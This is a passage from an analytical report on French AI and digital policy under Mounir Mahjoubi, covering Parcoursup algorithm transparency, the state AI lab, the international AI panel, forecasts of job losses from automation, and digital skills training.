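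Joissains had already answered the main part of this argument, writing that if a program rejected some applications without anyone reading them, there were no deliberations to protect. Forteza supported the exemption but said she still had doubts, because nobody yet knew how the committees would use the tool or whether their settings counted as source code. She also reminded deputies that two weeks earlier, in his AI speech, Macron had promised to publish the code of every algorithm the state used, beginning with Parcoursup.

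The final law kept the exemption. Vidal published the national code on 21 May 2018, the day before the first offers went out. This let outsiders check how the platform handled the rankings, but applicants needed the local settings to learn why a course had ranked them below someone else. In April 2020, in a case brought by the student union UNEF, the Constitutional Council accepted that deliberations could stay secret but required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it had used an algorithm. Mahjoubi had offered applicants an explanation of their own result, while the ruling gave the public some of the information his critics had wanted.

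### Ethics and the state AI lab

The Villani report went further than these laws. It proposed that a body of certified experts audit algorithms, and that designers assess the risk of discrimination before putting a system into use, much as they already did for privacy risks. It also recommended more research on explainable AI, ethics training for engineers, and a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI.

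Mahjoubi was cautious about new controls. In April 2018 the deputy Danièle Obono proposed that citizens examine public algorithms together with the CNIL's inspectors, a different scheme from Villani's with a similar purpose. Mahjoubi opposed it because transparency duties were already extensive and the CNIL was working on the subject, and said it was better to celebrate that work. But the CNIL report he cited, published in December 2017, was a study of ethics and could not replace regular inspections. In February he had drawn another idea from the report, that people might supervise algorithms by some means other than intervening in every individual decision, and had said "the future is there."

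After Mahjoubi left office, the government ruled out a new regulator for algorithms (Sénat, *Régulation des algorithmes*, 2019) but planned a shared team of data scientists to help existing regulators. It also set up a pilot ethics committee in December 2019.

The state AI lab was a more practical result of Villani's advice. France promised it in its 2018–2020 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international programme in which governments make commitments and independent reviewers assess them. Mahjoubi's office was responsible for the commitment. The government planned to publish each ministry's AI road map in 2018, invite public bodies to propose projects, and open the lab in the first half of 2019, with a core team of data specialists inside DINSIC.

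The Open Government Partnership's *State AI Lab* rated the ambition of this plan "low" and its potential impact minor. It found that the plan was mainly meant to arouse interest in AI within the administration and did not strictly require any working project or training for officials. It also advised France not to carry the plan over to the next one, because it gave citizens no new way to take part or hold the government to account.

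They judged the results better and called the commitment substantially complete. The lab existed and had chosen fifteen more projects in 2020, after its first six. But they could find only one published road map, from the armed forces ministry. The projects were modest and practical. The agriculture ministry wanted to use customers' online comments to decide which restaurants to inspect, according to the Sénat answer, and the biodiversity agency wanted to target its environmental checks better. A hospital in Toulouse was working on summaries of medical reports for meetings where doctors discuss a case. In all three, AI would help people decide where to look or what to read, so the ban on basing a decision solely on self-learning algorithms would not prevent them.

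### The international panel on AI

Mahjoubi's main role in AI policy abroad was to present and promote a plan for an expert panel, which Macron had already decided on. Macron proposed the panel in March 2018 and agreed with the Canadian Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau, in June to work towards it. On 6 December, Mahjoubi represented France at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, when the two countries announced the mandate of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

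The panel was to bring together experts from research, business, civil society and governments. They would study the effects of AI on matters such as human rights, privacy and work, and advise on its responsible use. The panel would have no power to make rules. Macron's comparison with the climate panel was ambitious, because that body regularly reviews a whole field of science and its member governments approve the summaries line by line.

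Mahjoubi left office before the panel began work, and Cédric O took over the negotiations. The United States was reluctant, fearing that the new body would burden innovation and duplicate the work of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. France and Canada renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI and placed its secretariat at the OECD. It started in June 2020 with fifteen members, including the United States, India and the European Union, and had expert centres in Montreal and Paris. Its working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. They mostly produced separate studies and pilot projects rather than the regular scientific assessments that Macron's comparison had suggested.

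In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI. The merged body kept the partnership's name and had 44 members. A year later the United Nations created an independent scientific panel to publish annual assessments of AI. The panel is much closer to what Macron had proposed in 2018.

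## Jobs, training and digital skills

Mahjoubi spoke at length about AI and employment in a Senate debate on 25 October 2017. Claude Malhuret, whose group had asked for the debate, opened it by saying that the first two industrial revolutions had created millions of jobs, but that many experts feared this one would destroy more jobs than it created. He thought surgeons and radiologists might be among the most threatened within thirty or forty years.

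According to the Sénat's record, Mahjoubi replied that some jobs were certain to disappear, while others would change and new ones would appear. He would not say how many, and he thought none of the figures people were quoting (10, 50 or even 100 per cent) could be certain. The pace of change mattered more to him, and he believed governments could influence it, mainly by improving people's skills.

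### Forecasts of job losses

The best-known forecast at the time came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk over about twenty years. The consultancy Roland Berger put the figure for France at 42 per cent. The Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (COE), an advisory council on employment attached to the Prime Minister, thought that only 10 per cent of French jobs might disappear, but that machines could take over more than half the work in another 50 per cent. Villani and colleagues, who reported all three estimates, warned that the effects of AI were hard to separate from those of robots and older kinds of automation.

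These studies measured different things. Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs machines could technically do, not how many employers would cut. The COE looked at the tasks within each job and considered a task easier to automate if a machine set its pace, it followed strict instructions, someone else dealt with any problems, and it involved little contact with the public.

In a written reply to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government predicted that half of all jobs would change within ten years, that 10 to 20 per cent would be new and that automation and other changes threatened another 10 to 20 per cent. The overall effect was unclear because these ranges allowed for anything from a net loss of 10 per cent of jobs to a net gain of 10 per cent.

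On 9 October 2017, Mahjoubi and the labour minister, Muriel Pénicaud, had already commissioned their own study from the government's policy research body, France Stratégie (2018), which delivered its report on the day Macron announced the AI strategy. The report, Benhamou and Janin's *Intelligence artificielle et travail* (2018), was meant to complement Villani's broader work. In its summary, France Stratégie criticised the debate between optimists and those predicting mass unemployment as unproductive. It also said the spread of AI at work would depend on its cost, the available skills, regulation and public acceptance. This partly supports Mahjoubi's view that politics could affect the pace, although a French government had little control over the cost of the technology.

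His caution about numbers still looks sensible. In the 2025–26 session, the Assemblée nationale's social affairs committee held a round table on *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, and the rest of the title was a question about whether these effects could be predicted at all.

He was less cautious about repetitive work. When the senator Jacques Grosperrin asked about it, Mahjoubi said that all repetitive manual jobs would disappear unless they required creative manual skill, and that only the date was unknown. This was a bolder forecast than the COE's, and it concerned robots in general, which had been replacing factory workers long before the recent advances in AI. But he expected AI to help doctors and judges with their work and leave the decisions to people.

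### Income for people who lose their jobs

Senator Joël Labbé expected driverless vehicles to replace several million drivers and asked how France would share the wealth the vehicles created. Senator Fabien Gay asked whether Mahjoubi would support using AI to reduce working hours.

Mahjoubi did not answer either question directly. He told Gay that there might one day be too few jobs for everyone. Over the next five to fifteen years, he said, people might spend months or even years out of work while they retrained, and they would need enough to live on. But he rejected a universal basic income, saying the question did not yet arise. The government's answer was a €15 billion skills plan and unemployment insurance extended to the self-employed and people who resigned.

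This would help someone between two jobs much more than it would help a driver who never found another job. It also left open how the gains from automation would reach people who did not own the machines.

Another senator, Olivier Cadic, was more optimistic and asked how the government would identify the new occupations. Mahjoubi talked instead about giant companies whose employees might one day live on floating islands in international waters. Cadic repeated his question and said that the industry ministry's 1995 book on the hundred technologies that would matter most to French industry by 2000 had not mentioned the internet.

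### Small firms

Small firms provided half of French employment, Mahjoubi told the deputies that afternoon, and "all these jobs" would be in danger if those firms failed to adopt digital tools. He had given some evidence in a September hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. France's large groups were among the top five in Europe for their use of digital technology, but its small firms ranked seventeenth by the share that had sold anything online in the past year. Local shops and producers were running out of customers nearby and needed to find others elsewhere. His argument had little to do with AI, because the danger he described was losing customers to competitors with better websites, which could happen without a machine replacing any staff.

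The argument is sound, but the figure of half of all jobs exaggerates the danger. It counts everyone who works in a small firm, including plumbers and hairdressers, whose work cannot easily be replaced by a website. The 20 to 40 per cent rise in sales that he promised also might not create many jobs nationally. If a bookshop puts its catalogue online and takes customers from the bookshop in the next town, the country gains few jobs or none. The country benefits only if the new customers come from abroad, would otherwise have used a large foreign platform, or would not have bought anything.

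To help these firms, the government appointed Philippe Arraou, a former head of the accountants' professional body, to lead a mission on their digital transformation. Economy ministry officials would identify suitable firms and show them simple first steps and ways to pay for them. Involving accountants made sense because they already advised many small businesses, but Mahjoubi had admitted in September that accountants and local consultants often ran small firms that were also behind. His first target, 100,000 firms in a year, was about 3 per cent of the 3 million. Reaching the one or two million he mentioned in October would have made a real difference, but he gave no budget for it.

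### Technicians and founders

Mahjoubi believed that employers had been wrong to recruit only programmers and engineers. He told senators that France needed to train several hundred thousand technicians and that its training system was not ready. Small firms, for example, would need technicians to keep their computers secure. He had worked as a technician himself, helping nearly 9,000 people over the telephone.

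Mahjoubi's preferred model was the Grande école du numérique, which, despite its name, was a network of several hundred approved courses around the country. The courses lasted six months to two years, required no earlier qualification and led to a certificate rather than a degree. He told deputies that a student might be a sixteen-year-old who had been thrown out of school or a forty-five-year-old changing careers for the second time.

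By his account, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, students could go straight from these courses into a job, and more than 90 per cent found work. He gave no source for this figure and did not say whether the jobs were in their field of study. Even if it was accurate, the figure described people who had chosen these courses when employers were short of technicians. It is therefore weak evidence that the same courses would work as well for several hundred thousand people, many of whom might have preferred to keep their old jobs.

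Mahjoubi and Pénicaud had a sensible way to reduce that risk. They asked companies to say within weeks how many people they would hire in certain digital occupations. The government would then create training places from early 2018, provided that the companies took the trainees as interns and later recruited them. Several had already agreed. This also partly answered Cadic, because employers would identify the jobs themselves. But they could only report shortages they already had or expected soon. Mahjoubi had told senators that the state sometimes took nearly ten years to close an outdated course and open a new one, and it could not learn from hiring pledges which courses would be outdated next.

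French Tech Diversité, the programme for founders from poorer districts, could create only a small number of jobs. It began with 35 companies, and Mahjoubi wanted it to support twice as many in its second year. In September he had praised about eighty of France's fastest-growing young companies for creating nearly 6,000 jobs, or about 75 each. If the first 35 companies had each created that many, which was unlikely, the total would have been about 2,600.

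The programme was easier to justify as a way of finding companies that investors missed. Mahjoubi argued that the same kinds of founders kept starting the same kinds of businesses. Half of the first group were women, while he said women made up one in five founders across the digital sector. He also said that before the programme, nobody had allowed Bpifrance, the public investment bank, to pay for a founder's first months.

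### The workers most at risk

Villani's report instead started with the people whose jobs machines might take. It reproduced the COE's list of the most exposed jobs, about 1.5 million in all. Cleaners were by far the largest group, with 320,000, followed by skilled workers in process industries such as chemicals, with 96,000. The list also included warehouse workers, home helps, cooks and cashiers.

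The report proposed a public laboratory to study how work was changing, and support aimed at the jobs most likely to be automated. It also proposed testing new ways of funding vocational training that reflected how technology shifted value between businesses. This came closer to answering Labbé's question about sharing the gains than anything Mahjoubi said in the debate.

Villani was also concerned about people who would keep their jobs. Someone who spends the day following a program's instructions, or who no longer has a say in how the work is done, may be worse off even if the pay is the same. The report therefore proposed an index of how well people and machines work together in a company, negotiations with staff about new technology, and a law on working conditions. Mahjoubi often said that France should balance "performance and humanity", but on employment he applied this mainly to people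 without jobs or skills, and said little about how software might be used to manage people who had jobs.

Mahjoubi addressed job displacement more frankly than one might expect from his speeches on small firms and start-ups, but most of the measures he promoted himself were designed to fill vacancies. A warehouse worker could use them to become a network technician if there was a course nearby and they had an income during it. Someone who struggled to use a computer would first have to learn the basics.

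### The 13 million

By Mahjoubi's count, 13 million people, about 20 per cent of the population, could not use digital services. He told the Senate that basic skills took between fifteen and forty hours to learn. He told deputies that three quarters of this group could manage alone after a few dozen hours of help, but that the rest, 5 per cent of the population, would always need someone to complete official procedures with them.

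The total of 13 million was approximate. In September he had given the same figure, but had also said that between 20 and 30 per cent of French people reported difficulties with online procedures, which would mean as many as 20 million. The 13 million also included people who were very old, disabled or unable to read French well, so it was not a count of workers.

Teaching the others, nearly 10 million people, for twenty hours each would have taken almost 200 million hours. In groups of ten, that would have required about 12,000 trainers working full time for a year. Many of the associations that used to do this work had closed or cut staff, because towns lost interest once most families had the internet at home. The remaining associations and the advisers employed by public services often worked separately. Mahjoubi said an adviser paid by the family benefits office could help someone with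 its forms, but not with a form from the job centre.

He had hoped to have a national strategy ready by December 2017. He launched it that month at the charity Emmaüs Connect in Bordeaux, but much of it still had to be worked out. He explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Plan numérique* that government services, social agencies and local authorities would spend the next three months deciding how to find the 13 million, who could help them and how to pay for that help. Each département would then draw up its own version in the second quarter of 2018.
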